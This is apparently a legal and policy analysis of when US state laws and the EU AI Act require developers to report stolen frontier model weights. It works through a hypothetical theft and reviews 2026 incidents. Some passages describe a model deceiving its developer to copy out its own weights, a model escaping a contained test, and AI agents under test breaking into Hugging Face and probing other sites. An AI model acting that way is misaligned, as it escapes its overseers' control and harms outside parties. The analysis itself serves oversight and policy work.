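| "Critical safety incident" for whistleblowers | Separate definition that adds property loss and covers all foundation models | No whistleblower rules | Same definition as for reporting |
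| Reports on models below 10^26 operations | Encouraged | No provision | Encouraged |

Most of these will rarely change the answer. The definition of "frontier developer" makes it slightly less certain whether a company must report weights stolen partway through training, because the Illinois wording doesn't mention intention, which gives the company more room to argue that it isn't covered yet. Under the definition of "person", a government laboratory that lost the weights of a frontier model it had trained would have no duty to report the loss in New York or Illinois. New York also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a research computing group, by name.

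The laws differ more in how officials could change them. The New York State Senate's text lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency. The office might use this power to require reports of thefts that have injured nobody, without new legislation. A developer could argue that an agency can't rewrite the legislature's definition of a reportable incident, so such a rule might well end up in court.

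California's officials have less discretion. Cal OES can make regulations that designate equivalent federal rules for developers to follow instead. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but this requirement doesn't cover "critical safety incident". Officials in New York and Illinois must include any recommended changes to their state's act in their annual reports, first due in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

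### The 400-gigabyte theft under each law

This example again uses the hypothetical developer with a one-terabyte model, whose traffic records show that 400 gigabytes went out over three days. Here, training took more than 10^26 operations, the company sells the model in all three states, and the theft happened in November 2026. The table gives the result under each clause for that theft and for two variations.

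| Clause | A person copied the weights; no known injury | A person copied the weights; one injury traced to the copy | The model copied its own weights by deceiving the developer; no known injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes | No |
| Catastrophe | No | No, unless the incident exceeds 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control | No | Possibly, on the broad reading of the phrase | No |
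| Deception | No | No | Yes, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

If there is no known misuse, the developer has no duty to report in any of the three states. New York's and Illinois's acts aren't yet in force in November 2026, but the answer would be the same if they were. It doesn't matter yet whether the 400 gigabytes are part of the file or a complete compressed copy, because even proof that a hostile government holds the whole model would not create a duty to report under these laws.

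Even an explicit threat from the thief might not trigger the faster reporting rule that all three acts have for emergencies. That rule applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If the thief announced a plan to use the model in a poison attack, the risk would be imminent, but there would be no critical safety incident because nobody would have been hurt yet. A sensible company would call the police about such a threat even if the rule didn't apply.

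The theft can still become reportable later, because none of the acts limits the time between the breach and the injury. The developer should therefore keep its logs, a copy of the exact model version that was taken and a record of why it decided not to report. It also needs a way to learn of any misuse of the stolen copy.

**An injury traced to the copy.** In March 2027 a man releases a toxic gas and burns one person's lungs. Police find a 400-gigabyte file on his computer, and the developer confirms that it is a compressed version of its model. The saved conversations show that the model, with its refusals removed, corrected a mistake that had made his earlier attempts fail. The developer must report to California because the incident satisfies the weights clause. The weights were exfiltrated without authorization, one person suffered a bodily injury, and the copy made a difference to the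 outcome.

The developer should probably report to New York and Illinois too, although the theft happened before their acts took effect. The weights clause describes a breach that results in injury, so the incident was arguably incomplete until March 2027, when both acts were in force. The developer could argue that the duty covers only breaches that occur after 1 January. Neither act has a provision on breaches that occur before that date but cause injury after it.

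The facts could easily be less clear. If the conversations contained only instructions from a standard chemistry textbook, the exclusion for publicly accessible information would not settle whether the breach was reportable, because it is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, not the weights clause. The causal link would still be weaker, since he might have found the same instructions without the model. If police had found no file, only a message in which he bragged about using "a leaked AI", I doubt that alone would be enough for the developer to form a reasonable belief, but it would be a good reason to ask the police for more evidence.

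### Models below the frontier threshold

If the same model had taken 8 × 10^25 operations to train, the developer would have no duty to report the breach in any of the three states, even with the injury traced to the copy. California's codified reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's text does the same, while New York's has no such provision.

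The definition of a critical safety incident refers to frontier models throughout, so strictly speaking a smaller model can't have one. The only sensible reading of the invitation is that the developer should apply the four tests to the smaller model as if it were a frontier model. The invitation would then cover the injury in March 2027 but not the theft in November 2026.

It also applies only to frontier developers, so it doesn't cover a company that has never trained a model above the threshold. Such a company could try the channel that each state must provide for the public to report critical safety incidents.

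## Deciding whether a breach is reportable under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's definition of a reportable event requires harm, much as the state laws do, and does not mention security breaches, but the Code of Practice does, and gives the exfiltration of model weights as an example. Whether the EU requires a developer to report a theft that has harmed nobody therefore depends on how the two texts are interpreted together and whether the developer has signed the Code.

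### The four harms in Article 3(49)

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and, "without undue delay", report "serious incidents". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, quotes the provision in full. The definition is in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reproduces. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

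- someone's death, or serious damage to their health;
- a grave disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that nobody can reverse;
- a breach of EU rules that exist to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The list is broader than the American ones because it includes rights and infrastructure and sets no billion-dollar minimum for property damage. Its threshold for injuries is higher, though, because harm to health must be serious. A broken wrist would probably qualify in California but might not in the EU.

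A developer would struggle to fit a theft of weights into any of the AI Act's four categories of serious incident. It could call the theft serious harm to property, but it still has its own copy. Unpublished weights would also most likely count as trade secrets, and the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets deliberately avoids creating an exclusive right in the information. The fundamental-rights category fits better if the intruder also took other data, such as users' conversations, because a developer that failed to protect them may have infringed EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

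The definition of a serious incident also refers to an "AI system", while Article 55 regulates models. Under the Act, a model is a component that needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. A weight file in storage is not a system, so copying it is hardly an incident "of an AI system". But a thief who loads the copy into a chat program then has an AI system. If that program's answers help someone commit a murder, the death could make the event a serious incident, because the definition does not require the developer to have built or run the system.

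The causal link can be indirect. The Commission also accepts an indirect link in its draft guidance on Article 73, which sets a parallel duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) covers that guidance.

### Exfiltration in the Code of Practice

Measure 9.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets reporting deadlines for four groups of events. Three restate the harms in Article 3(49), but the group in Measure 9.3(2) has no counterpart in the Act. That measure gives signatories five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks", if their model's involvement led to the breach.

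Under the Code's glossary, mere access to weights or "associated assets" in their secure storage counts as exfiltration, whether by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. This includes an intruder who opened the file and kept nothing, so a developer with inconclusive traffic records doesn't have to establish that a copy left the network. An intruder who had permission to read the file falls outside the definition if complete logs show that they never did. The glossary does not define "associated assets", which might include the keys that decrypt the weights or the code that runs them.

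The Code's definition is less clear about insiders. The state laws refer to unauthorized *acts*, which plainly include an employee taking home weights that they may open only at work. The Code refers to an unauthorised *actor*, but this employee is authorised to access the weights. A regulator would probably still apply the definition, because the Code lists disgruntled employees and industrial spies among the threats that signatories must protect their weights from, and one of its recitals calls for a purposive interpretation.

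Weights accidentally placed in a public folder are arguably no longer in the definition's "secure storage" when a stranger downloads them, although moving them to that folder took them out of secure storage. Reconstructing weights from a model's answers seems to fall outside the definition altogether, because nobody accesses the stored file.

### Whether a theft without harm is a serious incident

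The argument for reporting such a theft relies on the word "including". Under the Code's glossary, the word introduces a non-exhaustive set that is "the minimum required by the term referred to". So a "serious cybersecurity breach" must at least cover the exfiltration of weights, and a signatory can't argue that a particular theft was too minor to be serious.

Measure 9.3 covers the harms in the Act and then adds serious breaches, which the Act does not list. This suggests that its drafters regarded a serious breach as reportable in itself. The Commission, which enforces the Act, approved the Code with this addition in August 2025.

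The glossary expressly includes exfiltration by an unauthorised actor, which suggests that an ordinary theft of weights can be reportable. A developer that would rather not report could argue that the measure applies only if "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" the breach. On this reading, the model must do something, such as hack another company or copy out its own weights, so a burglar copying the file would not qualify. But the glossary's words would then apply only in unusual cases, such as when an intruder tricks the developer's own AI agent into handing over the file.

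The developer has a better argument based on the Act's definitions. Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, a term the Act defines, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definition prevails over any competing interpretation. On this view, Measure 9.3(2) affects only *when* a developer reports, and a theft still has to cause one of the four harms before it is reportable. The measure would still have a purpose, because it would shorten the deadline for a breach that did cause harm. If a theft led to a death, the developer would have five days to report instead of the ten that the Code otherwise allows for deaths.

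This argument is coherent, but it oddly implies that if a model secretly copied itself to an outside server, the incident would not be reportable until someone died or something broke. Yet the Code gives self-exfiltration as an example and includes loss of control among the systemic risks that signatories must assess.

Outside commentary leans towards reporting but doesn't settle the matter. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the European Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. They link to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that disagrees with them should expect to have to argue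 its case.

A signatory to the Code should probably treat any confirmed unauthorised access to the weights of a released systemic-risk model as reportable. Reporting carries little legal risk, since under a recital of the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The narrower reading is more useful as a defence against a fine. The Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Those fines are for breaches of the Act, and departing from a voluntary code is not automatically a breach. To fine a signatory for not reporting a theft with no known victim, the Commission would probably have to show that Article 55 itself required the report.

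### Developers that have not signed the Code

The Code does not bind companies that have not signed it, such as Meta. Their duty to report comes only from Article 55 and the definition in Article 3(49), so they probably do not have to report a theft that has harmed nobody. xAI counts as a signatory for this purpose because it signed the safety and security chapter.

The Code can still affect non-signatories indirectly. The European Commission asks them to report how they intend to comply with the Act. Under its guidelines, they can do this by comparing their measures with the Code's, and should expect more requests for information than signatories.

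A company that writes such a comparison has to decide in advance whether to commit to reporting stolen weights. The AI Office can cite that commitment after a theft, or ask about weight theft if the comparison omits it.

### Updating the Model Report after a theft

Even a signatory that takes the narrow view of Measure 9.3(2) may have to tell the AI Office about a theft because of its Safety and Security Model Report. Signatories submit this report before they release a model. Under Measure 7.2 of the Code, the report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

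Measure 7.6 requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for releasing the model has been materially undermined. Theft of the weights will often meet this test. A developer might justify releasing a model that knows a lot about pathogens by pointing to its filters, its trained refusals and the security around its weights. A thief has already defeated the security, can run the model without the filters and can remove the refusals. The main exception is a model that is weaker than one whose weights anyone can download. Its theft adds little risk, and the Code exempts such models from its security commitment.

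The measure gives examples of grounds for an update, including a "near miss", which the glossary defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have materialised but ultimately did not. A theft with no known victim does not fit this definition well, because while the copy is in use, nobody can conclude that it ultimately caused no harm. The theft can still be grounds for an update without counting as a near miss, since the examples are not exhaustive and the test is whether the justification still holds.

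A near miss is not reportable on its own. Under Measure 9.2, a developer includes data on near misses in its report to the AI Office on a serious incident if its monitoring has found a pattern that it can reasonably connect to that incident. Suppose a developer blocks three attempts to copy its weights in the spring and loses them to a fourth in the autumn. The three blocked attempts did not need separate reports, but they belong in the report on the theft. The same measure requires a report to describe the chain of events behind an incident, so if a stolen copy injures someone a year later, the report on the injury has to include the original theft.

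Updating the Model Report takes much longer than filing an incident report because the developer has to repeat its full risk assessment. It has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update. Once the update receives its internal approvals, the developer has five business days under Measure 7.7 to give the AI Office access.

For example, if a developer discovers a theft on 2 November 2026 and approves the updated report on 14 December, the report must reach the AI Office by 21 December. A report under Measure 9.3(2) would have been due more than a month earlier. A developer acting in good faith may be able to delay the full update by up to another 15 business days if it sends an interim version.

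The update has to include a changelog explaining why the developer changed the report, so it should disclose the theft. If the new assessment finds the risks unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model. Withdrawing it would cut off paying customers without stopping the thief from using the stolen copy, so a developer may prefer to argue that its service adds little to the risk that the thief has already created.

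### Weights of a model not yet released

A company's most valuable weights are often those of an unreleased model, which the Act may not cover. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on models before they reach the market. Article 3(63), which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. TNW accordingly describes the duties in Article 55 as starting once a model is on the market.

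Other parts of the Act suggest a wider scope. Recital 115 calls for a report if the development *or* use of a model causes a serious incident. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen well before release.

The Code goes further, committing its signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which a recital describes as including development before release. A developer could argue that "model" in the Code means a general-purpose model with systemic risk, that the Act's definition prevails here too, and that a research model does not meet that definition.

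The Commission's guidelines narrow the disagreement by defining a model's lifecycle. It starts with the main pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, and includes the provider's later development of that model. Developers often make a new version by training a released model further. If someone steals such a version, the developer has lost a version of a model that is already on the market, and the exemption is a weak reason not to report the theft.

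The Act probably doesn't require a provider to report the theft of a model from a fresh pre-training run, at least before any version of it is released. The Code's lifecycle wording gives signatories a good reason to report anyway, but the Commission would have difficulty enforcing it.

The Model Report does not fill this gap, because a developer normally has no such report until it is about to release the model. The developer's safety and security framework might fill it, because it covers models in development. Measure 1.3 requires a new assessment if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or the developer's adherence to it. A theft that got past the promised defences is a plausible ground. If the developer then updates the framework, the AI Office receives the update within five business days of its approval.

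The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the provision applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. This uncertainty matters for self-exfiltration, since a model that copies itself from a test environment to a rented server has also left the test. It is much less relevant when an outsider steals an unreleased model from storage, because the developer was not running a test.

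### The 400-gigabyte theft under the EU rules

The table gives the likely result for the hypothetical theft of 400 gigabytes of weights from a developer's network in November 2026, and for some variations on it. The original case assumes that the developer released the model in the EU after August 2025, so it cannot rely on the longer deadline for older models.

| Event | Developer has signed the Code | Developer has not signed |
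|---|---|---|
| A person copied the weights; no known harm | Report, on the better reading of Measure 9.3(2); probably update the Model Report | Probably no duty |
| A person opened the file; no sign of a copy | Same duty to report; a weaker case for updating the Model Report | Probably no duty |
| The model copied its own weights; no known harm | Report; the wording fits this case best | Probably no duty |
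| A person used the copy to injure someone seriously | Report | Report, if the copy contributed to the injury |
| A person copied the weights of an unreleased model from a new pre-training run; no known harm | Unclear; reassess the framework | Probably no duty |

In the toxic-gas example of March 2027, the developer would very probably have to report in the EU whether or not it had signed, because the injury is serious, the stolen model made a difference to the outcome, and an indirect link is enough. Article 3(49) does not restrict the victim's location, so an injury in California could be reportable in the EU.

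For self-exfiltration, the American state laws set a condition that the model must have deceived its developer. The Code has no such condition, so a signatory would have to report an agent that copied out its weights even if it left an accurate log entry.

### What companies reported in 2026

The incidents that the Commission is known to have examined in 2026 all involved models acting on other people's systems, and none was a theft of weights. The words "led to" in Measure 9.3(2) fit cases of models acting on other people's systems easily. These incidents are still the best available evidence of how the Commission and the largest signatories apply the rules.

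Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI was testing AI agents for hacking skill when they broke into Hugging Face in July, and that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its part on 21 July.

OpenAI said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). Commission officials said OpenAI informed them before going public, according to a Reuters report in Financial Express, *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Based on the dates of the two disclosures, OpenAI contacted the Commission within about five days of learning of the breach. The officials said Anthropic, whose models had hacked into three companies during tests, also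 informed them before going public.

Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it likely falls outside the Act because of the exemption for pre-release testing. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for the view that the hack arguably falls outside the Act's definition because it caused none of the four harms. These two readings of the article are compatible if the duty to report came from the Code, which lists cyberattacks, rather than from the definition.

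The Commission seems to think the matter is within its powers. Fischer and Presta, citing Euronews, report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI said that its unreleased model was chiefly responsible, so the investigation is some evidence that the Commission doesn't accept a broad exemption for unreleased models. But Sol was also involved, and the AI Office may be relying on Sol alone, which weakens this evidence.

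Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, and some of the agents tried to exploit security flaws in the site, according to a story by the Spanish news agency EFE in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. TNW reports that nothing was stolen and that no one has demonstrated measurable harm.

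News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported this incident to the Commission. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed in the context of the wiki that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. TNW, relaying Reuters, took the report to be about the wiki. However, on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki.

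Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, which would explain the conflict. The words EFE quotes do not identify the incident the report covered. A date in July would have pointed to Hugging Face, but he declined to say when the report arrived, so the conflict remains unresolved.

On 11 September, independent researchers wrote that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv presented this in its headline as a failure to follow the rules, but acknowledged in the article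 that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly, but OpenAI's conduct would also fit a straightforward reading of Measure 9.3(2). The intrusion at Hugging Face was plainly a cyberattack, whereas OpenAI disputes that its agents attacked RubyGems. Under this reading, a signatory would have to report a theft of its own weights, because the measure lists exfiltration alongside cyberattacks. It would also have a reason to avoid conceding that an ambiguous event was a breach.

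The Commission can ask about a breach before a company concedes that it is reportable. EFE reports that on 1 September the Commission confirmed sending formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Article 91 is the legal basis for such requests, and providers that give incomplete or misleading answers face fines. If a request covers security incidents, a provider may have to disclose a theft that it had no duty to report, and could be fined for a misleading answer.

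## Whether theft should be reportable before any harm is known

Earlier bills in California and New York would have required developers to report some thefts of weights that had injured nobody. The condition that a theft must cause injury to be reportable first appeared in a late amendment to California's SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois copied it.

### How the injury condition entered the laws

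California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of model weights as a safety incident if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", meaning roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to report incidents to the Attorney General, according to the digest in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, and AGORA's summary gives the deadline as 72 hours.

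In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models and lacked an empirical basis. He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

An early draft of SB 53 had a wider theft clause than SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom had vetoed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which described the draft for a hearing on 16 July, developers would have had to report any unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of the weights, regardless of risk or harm. The same draft's loss-of-control clause required death, injury or financial damage, so the drafters seem to have deliberately left a harm condition out of the weights clause. The committee's amendments that month kept the weights clause and also required developers to report the first time a model reached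 one of their own danger thresholds.

Industry groups objected to the incident rules. In August the Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, gave the example of an employee who briefly gains access to weights through a clerical error and changes nothing. The developer would have had to report that access. The association predicted "over-notification" and complained that the bill did not say whether the 15 days for reporting ran from suspicion, reasonable belief or confirmation.

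The injury condition appeared two weeks later, in amendments dated 5 September. According to the committee's analysis for 11 September, lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", partly by restricting some incidents to "those that actually result in harm". The analysis gives no separate reason for applying this restriction to weights. The Business Software Alliance's example would have justified an exception for accidental access by staff, but the amendments also excluded deliberate theft by a foreign intelligence service unless it caused injury. The same amendments removed the threshold-crossing trigger and mandatory audits.

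Anthropic supported the amended bill and listed incident reporting among its benefits. In its letter, as the committee reproduces it, Anthropic argued that legal duties would stop competition from pushing developers to cut back on safety and disclosure, but did not discuss the injury condition.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had nearly the same list of reportable incidents as SB 1047. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a theft was reportable if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Any known case of critical harm was also reportable. That version defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

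Hochul signed that text in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she had threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised by adopting much of the Californian text and keeping New York's 72-hour deadline. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) quotes her aim as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The amendment on the New York State Senate's site has California's injury condition word for word. The condition therefore seems to have reached New York as part of a package whose stated purpose was uniformity, which would be a reason to match California's threshold whatever it was.

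| Text | When a breach of weights was reportable | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | If it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Attorney General |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Always | 15 days | Attorney General |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | If it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days | Cal OES |
| RAISE Act as signed, December 2025 | If it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, per National Law Review; Attorney General, per MultiState |
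| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | If it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

### The case for reporting theft alone

The simplest argument for requiring reports before any harm is known is that a report filed after an injury comes too late to prevent that injury, and possibly the next one. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights, and the thief may have sold or shared it by the time someone is hurt.

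A second argument for early reporting is that the harm may never be traced to the theft. Data breaches are the closest precedent. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 24 of the largest breaches reported in the press between 2000 and 2005. It found evidence of fraud following four and no clear evidence for 18, and lacked the information to judge the other two. It also noted that thieves may hold stolen data for a year or more before using it.

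Those figures could mean that most thefts did no harm, or that victims of fraud couldn't tell which breach had exposed them. The Office said the full extent of the harm was unknown. Either way, a rule requiring reports only after proven harm would have covered about a sixth of these breaches. Since 2003, California's own data breach law has required companies to notify people when someone acquires their unencrypted personal information without authorization, whether or not anyone has misused it.

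Proponents also argue that the authorities can act only on thefts they know about. On 19 July 2019, the American bank Capital One confirmed that someone had taken data on about 106 million people. It told the FBI, which arrested a suspect on 29 July. The government said it believed it had recovered the data before she shared it. So the authorities can sometimes recover a stolen copy if the thief is an individual within reach of the police and has not shared it.

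Early notice is less likely to stop a thief working for a state. At a steady 1 gigabit per second, the thief can send the 400 gigabytes of the running example to another country in under an hour, so even a 72-hour deadline would rarely let anyone intercept the file. The better argument for early notice in such a case is that it protects others. In December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that intruders had stolen its hacking tools, and within days it traced the intrusion to a corrupted update from SolarWinds, a maker of network software. The US government ordered its agencies to disconnect the product, and later attributed the operation to Russian intelligence and imposed sanctions. The intruders had been inside some networks for months before the disclosure, and nobody got the stolen data back, but other victims could now remove the intruders.

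If a foreign intelligence service has stolen one developer's weights, it has probably tried to steal from other developers, perhaps through the same cloud host or software supplier. An early report would let the government warn those developers. It would also let biosecurity and cyber agencies plan for a hostile user who has a leading model without its safeguards. These benefits depend on the recipient passing the information on quickly, and neither an emergency services office nor a financial regulator is the obvious body to do that when the thief is a foreign intelligence service.

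### The case against

Experience with data breaches supports the Business Software Alliance's prediction of too many trivial reports. In September 2018, four months after the EU's data protection regulation took effect, a deputy commissioner at the UK's data regulator said that its breach line was taking about 500 calls a week, and that roughly a third of callers decided after talking to staff that they had nothing to report. Some companies reported everything because they thought they had to, or to be safe.

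Frontier AI would generate far fewer reports, however. The British line was on course for 26,000 calls a year. If 20 frontier developers each reported one event every week, which is a high estimate, the total would be 1,040 a year, and an office with a few trained staff could read them all. The more serious problem is that a real theft might be mistaken for a routine notice, though better drafting of the reporting rule could reduce that risk. California's data breach law exempts good-faith acquisition by an employee for the company's purposes, provided that the information goes no further. A similar exemption for weights would cover the clerical error.

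Early reports can be wrong. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the committee that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days, and past intrusions support their point. SolarWinds first said that up to 18,000 customers might have installed the corrupted update, and the White House later put the number actually compromised at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Fireworks AI's first notice, by contrast, understated its breach.

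SB 53 already lets a developer amend its report. The current injury condition adds to what a developer must establish before reporting a theft, because it has to link the theft to an injury as well as establish that someone took the weights.

According to the committee, the same groups had complained in July that developers could not feasibly report incidents in systems they do not control. The September amendment made this problem worse for stolen weights. The theft happens on the developer's network or a host's, where there are logs, but the injury happens elsewhere, and developers may learn of it only if the police contact them.

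Theft reports could themselves become targets. The Chamber's coalition warned that Cal OES would have to protect the quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments from "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors", and a file of recent weight thefts would interest the same people. In January 2024, intruders entered a system at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that held security plans from chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that the intruders had taken anything, but warned the plants that it was possible.

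A theft report could do particular damage if the thief read it while still inside the developer's network, because the thief would learn that the developer had noticed. This is a good reason to keep the first report short and limit who can open it. It is a weaker reason not to report, since SB 53 already requires large developers to send Cal OES confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, even when no incident has occurred. Lawmakers evidently thought the office could keep those summaries safe.

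Encode (2025), one of SB 53's sponsors, conceded in August 2025 that incident reporting would cost the state something but argued that avoiding catastrophic harm was worth far more. The Business Software Alliance was concerned about the burden on developers, because the people who write the report are often also trying to stop the intrusion. A short notice to one office is a small expense for a company with hundreds of millions in revenue. The burden is greater when the developer must meet other deadlines for the same breach, and for frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

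Penalties also affect how many reports companies file. A broad trigger with heavy fines gives them a reason to report everything, as the British regulator found. The Chamber's coalition objected to fines of up to $1 million for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. If lawmakers widened the trigger, a grace period for minor lateness would make the reports more useful.

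The objections support a narrower rule than the July 2025 draft, which covered any unauthorized access. They are much less persuasive against requiring a report when a developer has confirmed that an outsider copied the weights of a leading model. Such events will probably be rare, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

### Options between the two

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used a risk-based trigger. It would have excluded the clerical error, because an employee who looks at a file and leaves it alone does not make a mass-casualty attack more likely. The 400-gigabyte theft would probably have qualified if the developer's tests had shown that the model could help substantially with a biological weapon, since the thief can remove the model's refusals. The theft probably would not have qualified if the model were no more capable than those anyone can download.

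The two bills differed slightly in that SB 1047 required an incident to increase the risk of catastrophe, whereas New York's RAISE Act required it to provide evidence of an increased risk. If a foreign service reached the weights but the developer cut the connection before any data left, the attempt might not make a catastrophe more likely, but it would be evidence that a capable adversary wants the model. The developer would have more reason to report it under the RAISE Act.

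This trigger leaves the developer to decide whether the risk has increased, and the developer has reasons to decide that it hasn't. Florida's data breach law deals with a similar problem. It lets a company skip notifying the people affected if the company investigates, consults law enforcement and reasonably concludes that the breach is unlikely to cause them financial harm. The company must put that conclusion in writing and send it to the state. An AI law could require the same, so that a decision not to report would leave a record.

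Lawmakers could use the danger thresholds in developers' own safety protocols to decide which thefts are reportable. The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have required a developer to tell the Attorney General when a model first reached such a threshold, whether or not anyone had stolen it. If the same thresholds applied to theft, the developer would have settled the hardest question, whether the model is dangerous enough for its theft to count, before the breach. Developers already make such judgments. The committee cited Google's published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which Google reported that the model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's statement that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

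SB 53 as enacted requires large developers to publish how they define these thresholds. But each company sets its own, and one that set them high would have fewer thefts to report. Smaller frontier developers have no duty to set any.

A reporting rule for theft could require a brief, confidential early notice to a security agency and leave the fuller report until the developer knew more. This would meet much of the objection about targets and give the information to people who can pass it to federal investigators. According to National Law Review, the original RAISE Act sent incident reports to New York's homeland security division. Illinois now includes its homeland security office among the recipients, although only for incidents that meet the current definition. SB 53's emergency rule also has two steps, since the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours and still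 file its ordinary report with Cal OES, but it too applies only to critical safety incidents.

The committee quotes the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, which pointed out that reporting systems in other fields collect near misses and unforeseen hazards as well as injuries. The EU's Code of Practice does this to a limited extent through its rule on related near misses.

Aviation has gone furthest in collecting reports before harm occurs. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, controllers and other aviation staff since 1976, and it receives tens of thousands of reports a year. Analysts screen the reports, which keeps the volume manageable. People file them partly because the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. NASA also removes names before publishing reports. Keeping companies anonymous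 would be difficult with only a handful of frontier AI developers, since an account of an attack on a model of a certain size might identify the company without naming it.

### Proposals after the Hugging Face breach

All three states had the injury condition in their laws by 6 July 2026. Ten days later, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion that turned out to fall outside SB 53.

In August, OpenAI asked California to close that gap, though the change it requested would not cover stolen weights. The request is a notable shift in the industry's public position, because a year earlier a trade association that included OpenAI had written that SB 53's incident rules were vague and unworkable. The association was writing for all its members, so its letter is weak evidence of what OpenAI itself thought at the time.

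New York might not need a new statute. Its new office could use its power over additional reporting requirements to ask for confidential notice of thefts. That would be easier to defend in court than a rule that redefined "critical safety incident."

In California, the legislature would have to amend the law. The smallest change would be to delete "that results in death or bodily injury" from the weights clause, which would restore the July 2025 trigger for frontier models. An employee's accidental access would then be reportable again, unless lawmakers added an exception like the one in the state's data breach law.

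## When the reporting period starts and how long it lasts

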